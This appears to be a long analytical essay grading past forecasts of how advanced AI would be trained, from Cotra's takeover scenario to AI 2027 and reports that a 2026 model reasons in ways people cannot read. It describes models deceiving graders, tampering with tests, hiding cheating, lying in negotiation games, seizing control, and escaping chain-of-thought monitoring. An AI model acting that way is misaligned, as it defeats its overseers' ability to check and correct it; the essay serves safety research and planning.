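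On the opposite side, Steven Byrnes recalled in 2025 having said since about 2020 that powerful capabilities would require RL. Byrnes's example was an AI that conceives and founds an original business and grows it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. There would be no recordings of that business to train on, because no one has tried it. But it is hard to show that only RL could achieve something. Byrnes also proposed an invented chess variant in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares, and another commenter pointed out that editing the rules of an old chess program would give superhuman play without RL.

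Developers changed course quickly. In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated real RL on a language model in an open domain at scale (quoted in Willison, 2025). He explained that most useful work has no equivalent of winning a game. For example, it is unclear what objective reward a model should get for summarizing an article or telling a joke. OpenAI announced o1 the following month, and Karpathy later described RL from automatically verifiable rewards as the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025 (also quoted in Willison, 2025). The new RL spread first in mathematics and programming, where objective rewards are available, so Karpathy's explanation held up better than the impression that large-scale RL was far off.

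Those who expected developers to rely heavily on RL were therefore right. We don't know whether imitation would have been enough on its own, because the leading companies didn't test this. According to *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, imitation brought models to human level and RL then took them to expert level and beyond. Byrnes thinks imitation still supplied most of a model's abilities in 2026, which suggests that it achieved a lot, though Byrnes can reply that today's language models aren't yet the kind of powerful AI the prediction was about.

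For planning, a forecast that a method would be enough is different from a forecast that developers will use it. A planner who relied on the 90% estimate but overlooked its condition about racing would have been unprepared for 2025, even if imitation would have been enough.

### Cotra's recipe and its risk

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast was the most useful of these for safety planning because it tied a detailed training recipe to a particular danger, AI takeover. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra calls the recipe human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) and tells a story about an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex.

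Magma first trains Alex to predict text, video and other data. It then trains Alex to imitate what people do at a computer, perhaps from recordings of employees' screens and keystrokes. Finally, it trains Alex with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics puzzles, games, software and business advice. People decide what to reward, sometimes by rating the work themselves and sometimes by accepting an automatic measure such as a game score.

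Developers had already used all of these techniques. Cotra thought that, with larger models and harder, more varied tasks, the techniques could plausibly produce "transformative AI", which could automate research and cause explosive progress in science and technology. She mainly expected slower progress and more specialized models, but thought that the sooner transformative AI arrived, the more likely it was to come from something like HFDT.

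Cotra argues that training could be dangerous because graders make mistakes and have biases, so a deceptive answer sometimes scores higher than an honest one. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex, Cotra's hypothetical model, in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by lying about the solar system. A model that can do scientific research would understand that it is in training and know a good deal about the people who grade it. Cotra expects training to push such a model to "play the training game", which means looking as good as possible to the graders and disregarding what they intended whenever that raises its score.

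Suppose the graders can be fooled in a fraction f of episodes, and deception earns g extra points in each of them. Averaged over all episodes, the training game beats honesty by

advantage = f × g

Better graders reduce f and g, but they can't make the advantage negative, because a model that plays the training game deceives only where deception raises its reward, so honesty can at best earn the same reward. If f is 1% and g is 0.5, the advantage is 0.005 points. With β at 0.1, the earlier formula for how RL changes the odds implies that one round of training multiplies the odds of playing the training game by exp(0.05), or about 1.05. After a hundred rounds the factor is about 148. If the graders could be fooled in only one episode in 10,000, the same change would take 10,000 rounds. The frequency of grading mistakes therefore matters a great deal, even if Cotra is right that nobody can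 eliminate them.

One objection is that honesty may be simpler, or more common in the model before RL, so training settles on it first. Cotra was not persuaded, because it seemed dangerous to bet that deep learning would be powerful enough to produce transformative AI but would reliably fail to find a strategy that earns more reward. In the toy models of starting points described earlier, a common honest habit stays dominant only temporarily.

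In the paper's *Appendices*, Cotra considers some obvious remedies. Magma could have sixth-graders judge whether Alex was honest with third-graders, then have ninth-graders judge how it treats sixth-graders, and so on, in the hope that Alex learns to always expect a better-informed judge. But the sequence has to stop at the best judges Magma can find, and Alex can aim to please them. Magma could also make training more varied, but Cotra warns that this might backfire, because working out what earns reward helps in all unfamiliar tasks, where simple habits fail. Apollo Research's framework led to much the same prediction in 2026.

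At the end of the story, Magma puts huge numbers of copies of Alex to work on research. People lose track of what the copies are doing, and eventually Alex can get more of whatever it wants by seizing control than by continuing to please people. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalizes it, Alex may just learn to be more patient. Cotra thought a takeover was more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, HFDT works well enough to produce those models, and the companies take only basic precautions.

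### What changed when programs did the grading

Developers have largely followed Cotra's recipe of training a model first on prediction, then on imitation, then with RL on varied tasks. One of Cotra's deliberate simplifications was that Alex, the hypothetical model, learns from scratch in a single run, but developers now often train new models partly on the output of old ones.

The greater change was in the source of the reward. Cotra expected a mixture of human ratings and automatic signals, but concentrated on human ratings because they were more controversial. Many researchers already agreed that fully automatic rewards were risky, but were mostly optimistic about human feedback. RL from automatic checks then expanded rapidly, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits it with higher scores on mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models still go through large amounts of RLHF,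 though, as Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

A model graded by unit tests can't raise its score through flattery, but it may be able to edit the tests. Cotra foresaw this kind of problem too. The *Appendices* describe a model that alters the logs of its own actions, or rewrites the rating software so that a "thumbs down" is recorded as a "thumbs up". But Cotra considered such tampering more speculative than subtle manipulation of human judgment, because people would recognize it as a blatant violation and punish it. Since then, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, METR and elsewhere have documented the cruder kind of cheating much more clearly than the subtle kind.

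The evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people is weaker. Karpathy wrote in 2024 that a model under RLHF soon learns to "game the reward model", but that isn't the same as misleading a person. A study published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reported that RLHF had made models better at misleading people in question-answering and programming tasks. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, disputes this because of bugs in the experiment. The critics have only partial results to show that fixing the bugs removes the effect, but they consider the bugs serious enough to threaten the conclusion. For now, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the study.

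Cotra also anticipated which fields would be easier to grade. Requiring a model to prove its claims should work well in mathematics and physics, where a demonstration can take little effort and settle the question, and much less well in policy or economics, where people can read the same evidence differently. This resembles the present division between work that programs can check and work that needs a judge. If developers extend RL to the latter, the original argument about fallible graders will apply more directly than it does now.

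Cotra said it would be reassuring if researchers could correctly predict specific ways that a model would behave other than the one they rewarded. For example, they might show that a model can recognize red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple objects. Many such successes would suggest that people understand how training falls short of maximizing reward. The 2026 experiments don't meet this standard. Kimi K2.5 learned to cheat without becoming strongly attentive to its grader, which is mildly encouraging, but the researchers discovered this afterwards rather than predicting it.

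A safety researcher who took Cotra's forecast seriously in 2022 would have rightly examined what graders reward and distrusted good behaviour during tests. One who concentrated on the biases of human raters would have been less ready for models that exploit faulty code. The forecast concerned systems able to overpower humanity, so the fact that no AI system has taken over doesn't refute it.

### Comparing the forecasts

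| Forecast | Mechanism | Outcome | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13 | Many approaches, led by cognitive science | Neural networks, hardware and data succeeded together | The list of options may omit an important method |
| Hanson, 2016 | Brain emulation before ordinary AI | Ordinary AI is far ahead | Past rates of progress can mislead |
| Drexler, 2019 | Many specialized services | General models provide many services and also act as agents | Separate predictions from advice |
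| Christiano, 2016 | Existing methods, scaled up | Largely happened | A mere possibility can still guide research well |
| Gwern, 2016 | Tools become agents that learn by RL | Happened, though RL came later | Ask what customers will pay for |
| Gwern, 2020 | Larger networks, more data and computing power | Happened, then developers added much more RL | A correct route may be only the first stage |
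| Imitation optimist, 2024 | Imitation with light RL | Developers chose heavy RL | A sufficient method may go unused |
| Byrnes, from about 2020 | RL as a requirement for powerful AI | Developers adopted RL, but nobody has shown it was necessary | Adoption doesn't prove necessity |
| Cotra, 2022 | Prediction, imitation, then RL on diverse tasks | Largely happened, with more automatic grading | Ask where the reward comes from |

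Few of these forecasts can be graded on timing, because most include no date for the method, unlike Kokotajlo's scenarios, which go year by year.

Some verdicts depend on definitions. Drexler was mostly right if a service is any task that a customer can order from a model, but not if each service needs a specialized system. Gwern's supporters could count RL and longer reasoning as further scaling, which would make the 2020 forecast look better still. Byrnes's claim about the year 2020 rests on a later recollection. Cotra's recipe allows for "other metrics of performance" besides human feedback, and a critic could call that too flexible. But a footnote lists fully automatic rewards as a different approach, so developers who abandoned human ratings altogether would no longer be following the recipe.

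The selection is also biased, because people remember forecasts that came true or had famous authors. If 100 writers each picked one of ten routes at random, about ten would be right, and readers might later credit those ten with unusual insight. Christiano and Gwern gave reasons that we can check, which makes pure luck less likely, but we don't know how many equally well-argued essays from 2016 argued for a different route. The survey is less biased in this way, because it recorded a whole group's choices before anyone knew the outcome. About 40% of that group ticked neural networks, usually along with several other approaches.

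## How well did year-by-year scenarios predict the methods?

Most forecasters who named a technical route didn't say when developers would take it. A scenario writer has to, because a year-by-year story must include what developers do next. Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that uses dated trend lines instead of a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might develop from mid-2025 until it far surpasses people.

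All three works mix predictions about training methods with predictions about revenue, chip factories and politics. Readers have usually graded these predictions together, so it is hard to tell from the overall scores whether anyone foresaw the technical route.

### From text predictors to agents

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. In the story, companies in 2022 fine-tune very large models to answer questions or hold a conversation. Programmers also start to combine many calls to a model into larger programs, which Kokotajlo called bureaucracies. One of these might compare prices and reviews and then buy a USB stick, and a general assistant could use it whenever the assistant's owner wanted to buy something.

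By 2024 the models write notes to themselves, so that the text from one step becomes input for the next. The results disappoint people because the models get distracted and drift into gibberish. In 2025 developers lose interest in making models bigger and instead run them for longer before they answer. They also build a pretrained model into a larger system and train it all by RL until it plays Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, as well as human experts. In 2026 the same technique, applied to more games, produces assistants that do serious paid work.

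| Year in the story | Predicted method | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Fine-tune large models into chatbots | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| 2024 | Models write notes to themselves, with poor results | OpenAI announced o1, which reasons at length in writing, in September 2024 |
| 2025 | Run models for longer, inside larger systems | Reasoning models and agent software spread |
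| 2025 | RL on Diplomacy | RL on mathematics, code and web research |
| 2026 | RL on many games, leading to useful assistants | Useful agents arrived without the games |

Kokotajlo's story gets the order right and the dates nearly right. He was too pessimistic about written reasoning, which began to work well in the year the story has it failing. The story includes both things developers needed, written notes and RL, but its characters don't use RL to improve the notes until they start playing Diplomacy.

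### Thirty-five graded predictions

In February 2025 a reader of the essay picked out 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024 and graded them:

| Year | Predictions graded | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The last row in this table is the sum of the yearly rows. The grader's own total row lists 19, 8 and 6, which add up to only 33. The grader had found 33 predictions before a language model found two more, and probably didn't update the totals afterward.

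Just over half of the predictions were completely correct, and the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. This is impressive for a story that Kokotajlo expected to diverge from reality quickly. But the tally weights every prediction equally, so "the hype is building" counts as much as the prediction that models would write notes to themselves. The grader spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who published *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo two months later. The grader's impression was that the technical claims had held up better than the social ones.

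Some of the wording is loose enough to support opposite verdicts. The grader listed the claim that nothing "substantially bigger" would appear in 2024 among the most impressive predictions. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) discussed the essay with Kokotajlo and treated the same claim as a miss, because companies did train some bigger models that year. The story is also inconsistent about size, so a sympathetic reader can pick whichever number fits. The largest models have about half a trillion parameters in 2023, grow little in 2024, and have trillions in 2025.

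### Why developers didn't train on Diplomacy

Kokotajlo said in 2025 that if he could change the final two years of the story, he would mainly put less emphasis on video games, both as a product and as a way to train models. He told Collier that he had expected developers to combine the game-playing agents of the 2010s with language models, but had imagined this too literally. Developers did combine RL with language models, but they built the training environments out of mathematics, coding and web-research problems.

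An AI learned to play Diplomacy three years earlier than in the story. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. As Kokotajlo remembers it, Cicero did this well only because its opponents didn't know it was an AI. Scott Alexander, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, lists Diplomacy in *Introducing AI 2027* as happening in 2022 instead of 2025. That correction is fair if the story is judged as a capability forecast. For a route forecast, the date matters much less than the story's mistake about the path, since general agents didn't develop from Cicero.

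Developers can't have chosen mathematics and code only because a program can check the answers, since games also have clear winners. Kokotajlo points to money. Playing most video games requires a model to process many images, often in real time, which is expensive. Few customers would pay much more for a chatbot that plays Minecraft, while companies will pay a lot for working software. He thinks he should have done some rough arithmetic about the business.

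The choice of training task affects which problems a safety planner should study. Diplomacy rewards lying to other players. In the story, models often lie when researchers ask whether they plan to betray someone, but nobody minds because training taught the models to lie. Someone preparing for that future would study how AI systems manipulate people in negotiations. Developers instead chose coding tasks, which made tampering with tests the more pressing problem.

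The 2021 essay does include a simple case of reward hacking. A company rewards a chatbot for long conversations, and the chatbot starts stalling. The company notices and adjusts the reward, and the problem goes away. Real developers also patch their graders, but cheating has continued through several generations of models, and some models have learned to hide it.

Other parts of the story were worth believing. Its researchers set traps to see whether models will misbehave, get confusing results, and argue about what they mean, much as happened in 2025. Its chatbots talk about their feelings and desires in whatever way training has rewarded, so asking a model whether it is aligned doesn't settle the question. A planner who took this seriously in 2021 would have started work early on ways to check a model's motives without relying on its own account of them.

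The same planner might have missed how serious the situation was. Kokotajlo later said that an unfinished draft for 2027 had ended in an AI takeover, but that he found that part hard to write and published the earlier years first. Many readers who expected transformative AI to be decades away seem to have found the published years plausible, and he suspects they didn't notice what those years implied.

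### Reasoning to the next obvious step

Kokotajlo says he thought through what people could do with existing technology, then asked what would come next. Once a model predicts text well, the obvious next step is to train it to produce useful text, as a chatbot does. The next is to let it write a lot of text while working towards a better answer, and to let it search the web. After that, one model can call on another, and a third can review their work. He says getting the exact years right was partly luck.

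This method works best when each step needs only existing parts and somebody has a reason to pay for it. Its successes are less impressive if the steps were obvious to everyone in the field. One reader of the essay spent half an hour on the same exercise and predicted that research models would start using web browsers and terminals in 2022, and that pretrained models would displace earlier RL research on interactive tasks in 2023. Kokotajlo may therefore deserve more credit for putting the steps together and publishing them than for having more foresight than other specialists.

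A scenario also becomes less likely to be right as it adds steps. If each step has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is 51% for three steps and 21% for seven. Kokotajlo counts three transitions in the 2021 story, from text predictors to text generators, then to chain of thought, then to agents. *AI 2027* adds at least four more, including AI systems that keep learning while they work and completely new architectures.

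But a mistake in one step doesn't always make the next one wrong. In the story, assistants grow out of work on Diplomacy, but real assistants arrived without it because many kinds of RL could have produced them. A later step can still be right if it depends on a general fact (developers will use RL to turn language models into agents) rather than on the mistaken detail (the RL will use games). Planners reading a scenario could ask which details could change without altering the rest of the story.

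The dates deserve more suspicion than the order of events. Another reader suggested that someone who writes one chapter per year will tend to put about one development in each, and that the same person writing two-year chapters might spread much the same story over twice as many years. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to do with several forecasters.

### Aschenbrenner's handicaps

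Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is best known for counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in effective computing power. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner expected larger training runs to add half an order of magnitude a year and more efficient algorithms to add another half, which together would multiply effective computing power by ten every year. These predictions are about inputs and would fit many different training methods.

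Aschenbrenner claimed that current models had handicaps, and that removing them, which he called "unhobbling", would add capability beyond what extra computing power supplied. His examples included RLHF, chain of thought and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages.

Developers already used all three in 2024, so citing them as examples predicted very little. The general idea is almost impossible to refute, because any technique that makes a model more useful removes some handicap. An audit from June 2025 tried to test it by collecting published results. In one, DeepSeek raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0% by RL alone, with no further pretraining. The audit estimated that unhobbling had added about 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, and perhaps anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 (1.6-fold to 8-fold), a range that covers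 nearly any outcome. The estimate also treats a 4.5-fold rise in a score as comparable to a multiple of computing power, even though a model that starts at 50% can at most double its score, however much it improves.

Aschenbrenner was more specific about long reasoning. In his June 2024 essay, he asked what would happen if a model could use millions of tokens to think about a problem, and suggested that a small amount of RL might help it plan and correct its own mistakes. OpenAI announced o1 three months later. He had left the company only that spring and may have known about the work, so this is weaker evidence of foresight. But an outsider who read the essay when it came out would still have learned something true and important about the next stage of training.

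The main error was underestimating the amount of RL. Within about a year, xAI and others were spending heavily on it. A planner who expected only a little RL on top of a pretrained model might have assumed that the model's goals would still come mostly from pretraining. Aschenbrenner did warn that RL on long real-world tasks could teach a system to lie or hack because those strategies work. That was the right problem to prepare for, although the warning depends on RL in general, not on the details of unhobbling.

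Most evaluations of the essay don't address whether unhobbling was a good description of how models would improve. The 2025 audit found that investment, chip production and electricity demand were roughly following the predicted trends, while the largest single training cluster lagged behind and revenue was several months late. In 2026 some readers argued that the predicted arms race between the United States and China had not really begun. Aschenbrenner also thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, which is still possible.

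### What *AI 2027* said about training

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, then discarded the draft and started over. They called 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median dates were later, so the scenario moves faster than most of them expected. This makes its pace harder to judge.

In the story, a company called OpenBrain pretrains a model on internet text and then trains it to follow instructions. It uses other AI systems to teach the model a written specification of how to behave. The model practises coding and web browsing in training environments and becomes especially good at helping with AI research. OpenBrain's staff can't tell whether the model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things their evaluations can check.

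This accurately describes how companies trained models in 2025, but it was already accurate when the scenario was published that April. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledges this about the description of training to follow a specification, calling it "an easy one". A more informative prediction was that a company would keep updating a model instead of training it once. The project counts this as fairly successful, since outsiders generally believe that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are different continuations of one pretrained model, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. One reader had understood "frequently updated" to mean that a model would learn from new text every day or week, which would have been a much bolder prediction and, so far, a wrong one.

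The most useful prediction about method in *AI 2027* is in the chapter for late 2025, where the environments that teach OpenBrain's model to write code and browse the web also make it a good hacker, although OpenBrain wasn't aiming for that. A year after publication, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that these skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

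This prediction passes all five grading questions. It specifies a mechanism that did operate, the date was off by only a few months, and the developer gives the same reason as the forecasters. It would also have pointed safety work in the right direction, because a planner who believed it would have strengthened the isolation of test environments and given defenders early access to new models. Someone with a good capability forecast for programming might have reached the same conclusion, because hacking and programming are closely related. The prediction about training adds that a company probably can't avoid building a model that can hack just by leaving hacking out of the training tasks.

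### Sixty-five per cent of what?

According to the AI Futures Project, quantitative measures of AI progress in 2025 advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The quantitative measures include benchmark scores, time horizons, revenue, company valuations, computing power and how much AI speeds up research. None of them shows how a company trains its models. Computing power comes closest, but a company can use the same chips for pretraining or for RL. The 65% figure therefore applies only to the capability and business forecasts, and all the evidence about methods comes from the qualitative predictions.

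The figure also depends on how the graders average. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The project averaged the categories so that computing power wouldn't dominate. If it had averaged the individual predictions, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%.

The project did badly on one measure, how much AI was speeding up research. It estimated a much smaller speed-up than it had predicted, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story. The rate of improvement since then was closer to what it had expected, but a forecast that starts from a wrong estimate of the present will miss even if it gets the trend right.

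In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the story again and put the pace at 70% to 90%. That doesn't necessarily mean progress had accelerated, because they had also removed some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow. They judged the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. They called the mid-2026 chapter more of a miss. In that chapter China's government consolidates the country's AI projects into a single effort, and there is little sign of that.

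The forecasters changed their dates far more than their account of training. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved about two years earlier in seven months, from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026 and then to November 2027 in August, according to Lifland and colleagues.

A forecaster can also get the methods right and underestimate the pace. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd argued that pretraining, RL, longer reasoning and scaffolding would all keep improving AI until 2028. All four have so far, but Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his estimates of what AI could do by the end of 2026 were too low. *AI 2027* described a similar route in the spring of 2025 but predicted progress that was too fast, so agreeing on the methods did little to settle the pace.

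### Who grades the story

Kokotajlo and Lifland have an obvious interest in a good grade, since a successful forecast makes people take the next one more seriously. They have handled this fairly well by publishing their scores for each quantitative prediction, reporting results that make them look bad, and saying openly when they dropped old predictions, but they still chose which sentences to grade and how to interpret them.

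The story says that by late 2025 there are no longer incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote limits the prediction to behaviour that users didn't provoke, and users had partly provoked Grok. The project lists the incident as a possible counterexample without deciding whether it is one.

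Outside graders aren't always stricter. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that reality was only about a month behind the story at the end of September 2025, and considered the early predictions substantially vindicated. But the story began in April, so progress predicted for the end of August had taken six months instead of five. That is 83% of the predicted pace, and the gap will widen if that pace continues. The post also acknowledges that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

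FutureSearch's review shows how easily a reader can find matches in a detailed story. FutureSearch had some reason to look for mistakes, because it had contributed its own, more cautious forecast to the original project. In *AI 2027* the leading company sidelines or fires people who sympathize with AI safety. FutureSearch sees a parallel in February 2026, when the US government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of the government's terms. Both events involve politics and safety, but they happen to different people for different reasons. FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details of a story were right.

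The *AI 2027 tracker*, which follows 53 predictions, describes its most striking pattern as "risks before capabilities". If that is right, a planner who waits for a particular benchmark score before preparing for a danger could be late even if the forecast of the score is accurate. However, the pattern depends on which predictions the tracker counts as risks and how dramatic an incident has to be to count.

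Route forecasts could be tested more fairly if a forecaster and a critic agreed, before publication, on a short list of claims about method and on what evidence would show each one to be wrong. The hacking prediction would be easy to include, because evaluators can measure how well a model hacks and the developer can state whether it trained the model to do so. The claim that a model develops a "drive" to understand its tasks would need much more work, because almost any competent model could appear to confirm it.

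As one reader pointed out, *AI 2027* contains two stories. In the first, which runs until early 2027, companies extend methods they already use. In the second, AI takes over its own development and everything speeds up. The predictions graded so far come from the first story. The boldest claims about method, including neuralese, come from the second, and most of them aren't due until next year.

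## Did forecasters foresee reasoning that people cannot read?

In *AI 2027*, the leading company's models stop relying on words to reason in March 2027. This switch to neuralese is probably the scenario's most important technical claim for people who oversee AI systems, because it would remove a safeguard that developers already use, which is reading a model's reasoning.

### Why models write their reasoning down

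A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce a token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, calls this limit the model's depth. A chain of thought is a way around it. Developers adopted long chains of thought because they made models more capable, and their readability was a bonus.

Readable reasoning made sabotage much easier to catch in one of the tests in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (CoT is short for chain of thought). In this test, a model looks for sabotage in records of an agent's work, with a threshold that allows false alarms on 1.5% of innocent records. GPT-5.5 caught 99% of the sabotage when the records included the agent's reasoning, but 56% when they showed only its actions.

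People also need to be able to read the reasoning when they investigate incidents. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, led the group's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that a lack of reasoning transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'*.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, so a model that needs to write less will probably be harder to oversee, even if everything it writes is in plain English.

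### Two ways to think without writing

An ordinary transformer with 100 layers runs its computation through them once, then must put the result into a token before it can continue. It can also use internal results from earlier tokens, but each layer receives only results from the layers below it, so this doesn't let the model do more steps in a row without writing a token.

Recurrent depth lengthens the chain by running some layers more than once. If a model has L layers and runs a block of m of them r times, then

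unwritten depth = L + (r − 1) × m

A model with 100 layers that runs a block of 50 of them three times has a depth of 200, but it must still produce a token after those layers. Neuralese removes this requirement because the numbers at the end of one step go straight into the next. After n steps of depth L, the model has run through n × L layers without writing a token.

| Design | What carries the reasoning forward | Layers in a row without text |
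|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Tokens | 100 |
| Recurrent depth, with 50 layers run three times | Tokens | 200 |
| Neuralese, after 1,000 steps | Numbers inside the model | 100,000 |

Neuralese also carries more information per step. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). A model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. If it has 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it can hold 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much, though the model might not be able to use all of that capacity.

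Neuralese slows training. In pretraining, the whole text already exists, so a developer can normally process every position at once. With neuralese, each position has to wait for the internal result of the one before. Recurrent depth loops within a single position, which takes extra computation but still lets the developer process all positions at once. It is therefore a much easier change for a company to make.

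### What forecasters expected

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues described a company that feeds numbers from late in the network back to its early layers, so that the model can think for longer without writing out its reasoning. They thought companies hadn't yet done this because the gains were too small to justify slower training. They expected that to change by spring 2027, as techniques improved and more of training took place after pretraining. They also allowed for substitutes, such as an artificial language that people find hard to interpret, which makes the prediction harder to refute.

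Prediction markets gave similar dates. In August 2025, the 13 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) had a median of June 2027 and gave a 25% chance of a release before mid-September 2026. By November, the question had 49 forecasters and the median had moved to December 2027. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the handful of traders on *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* gave a 38% chance by the start of 2027 and a 54% chance by the start of 2028.

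These markets would treat recurrent depth differently. The Manifold question requires an architecture that can pass internal results through part of the network an arbitrary number of times before turning them into a token, so a small, fixed number of loops wouldn't count. Another market's creator ruled in November 2025 that any model with a block that reuses its weights would count. A third market, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, depends on whether people can follow the model's thinking, and it stood at 70% for the end of 2030. A new model could therefore count in the second market but not in the other two.

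A safety researcher who had discussed the question with people in the field collected six arguments for a switch to neuralese and seven against. One argument for the switch was that RL was taking up more of the training budget. RL usually gives its signal at the end of an attempt, so neuralese's need to work through steps in order is less of a handicap than in pretraining. Another argument was that a model with neuralese can do everything a text reasoner can, and can also think privately when that is more efficient.

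There were also reasons to expect reasoning to stay readable. All the text available for pretraining is in human language, and no comparable library of neuralese exists. Researchers have struggled with the instability of recurrent networks for 30 years. Developers and customers use readable reasoning to find out why a model went wrong, so companies have a commercial reason to keep it. Both sides could point to human thought, since some people report having no inner monologue, while most find it useful to write things down.

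The researcher remained undecided but leaned slightly more towards text than the markets did. One of the seven arguments against a switch to neuralese was the safety value of readable reasoning, but the researcher doubted that companies would keep reasoning readable for long if neuralese proved much more capable.

### Warnings without dates

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper argued that readable reasoning offered a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. The warning is hard to grade as a forecast because it is consistent with readability either lasting or disappearing. It was very good guidance, though, because companies could start measuring readability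 straight away.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, introduced a set of tests and raised the concern that monitorability might suffer from new training procedures, new data sources or even continued scaling. The concern about scaling is important because a company could lose some of its ability to monitor its models' reasoning just by improving them in the usual way.

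In March 2026 the evidence still looked reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase. No frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. The researchers described the test as an early warning and said they didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

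*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) made a broader forecast for the UK AI Security Institute in May. It drew on 25 expert interviews and described how the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the report covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. The report names several ways oversight could be lost, so its forecast doesn't depend on neuralese arriving.

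The most precise forecast came from Redwood Research in June. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff adapted METR's time horizon to measure the length of tasks a model can complete without any written reasoning. This horizon had doubled roughly every year. Their median forecast was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

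### The reports about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth, which can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

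Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. But several of the experts in Kahn (2026), *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, were worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. If one leading company loops its model's layers a little, competitors may loop theirs more, until nobody can follow the models' reasoning.

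Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report confused but did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth. He said the depth of its computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4" and promised more details of the architecture later. Kahn also reports that several OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which nearly confirms the story. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

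Pachocki and Greenblatt had both signed the July 2025 warning. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the warning had asked developers to report this kind of change.

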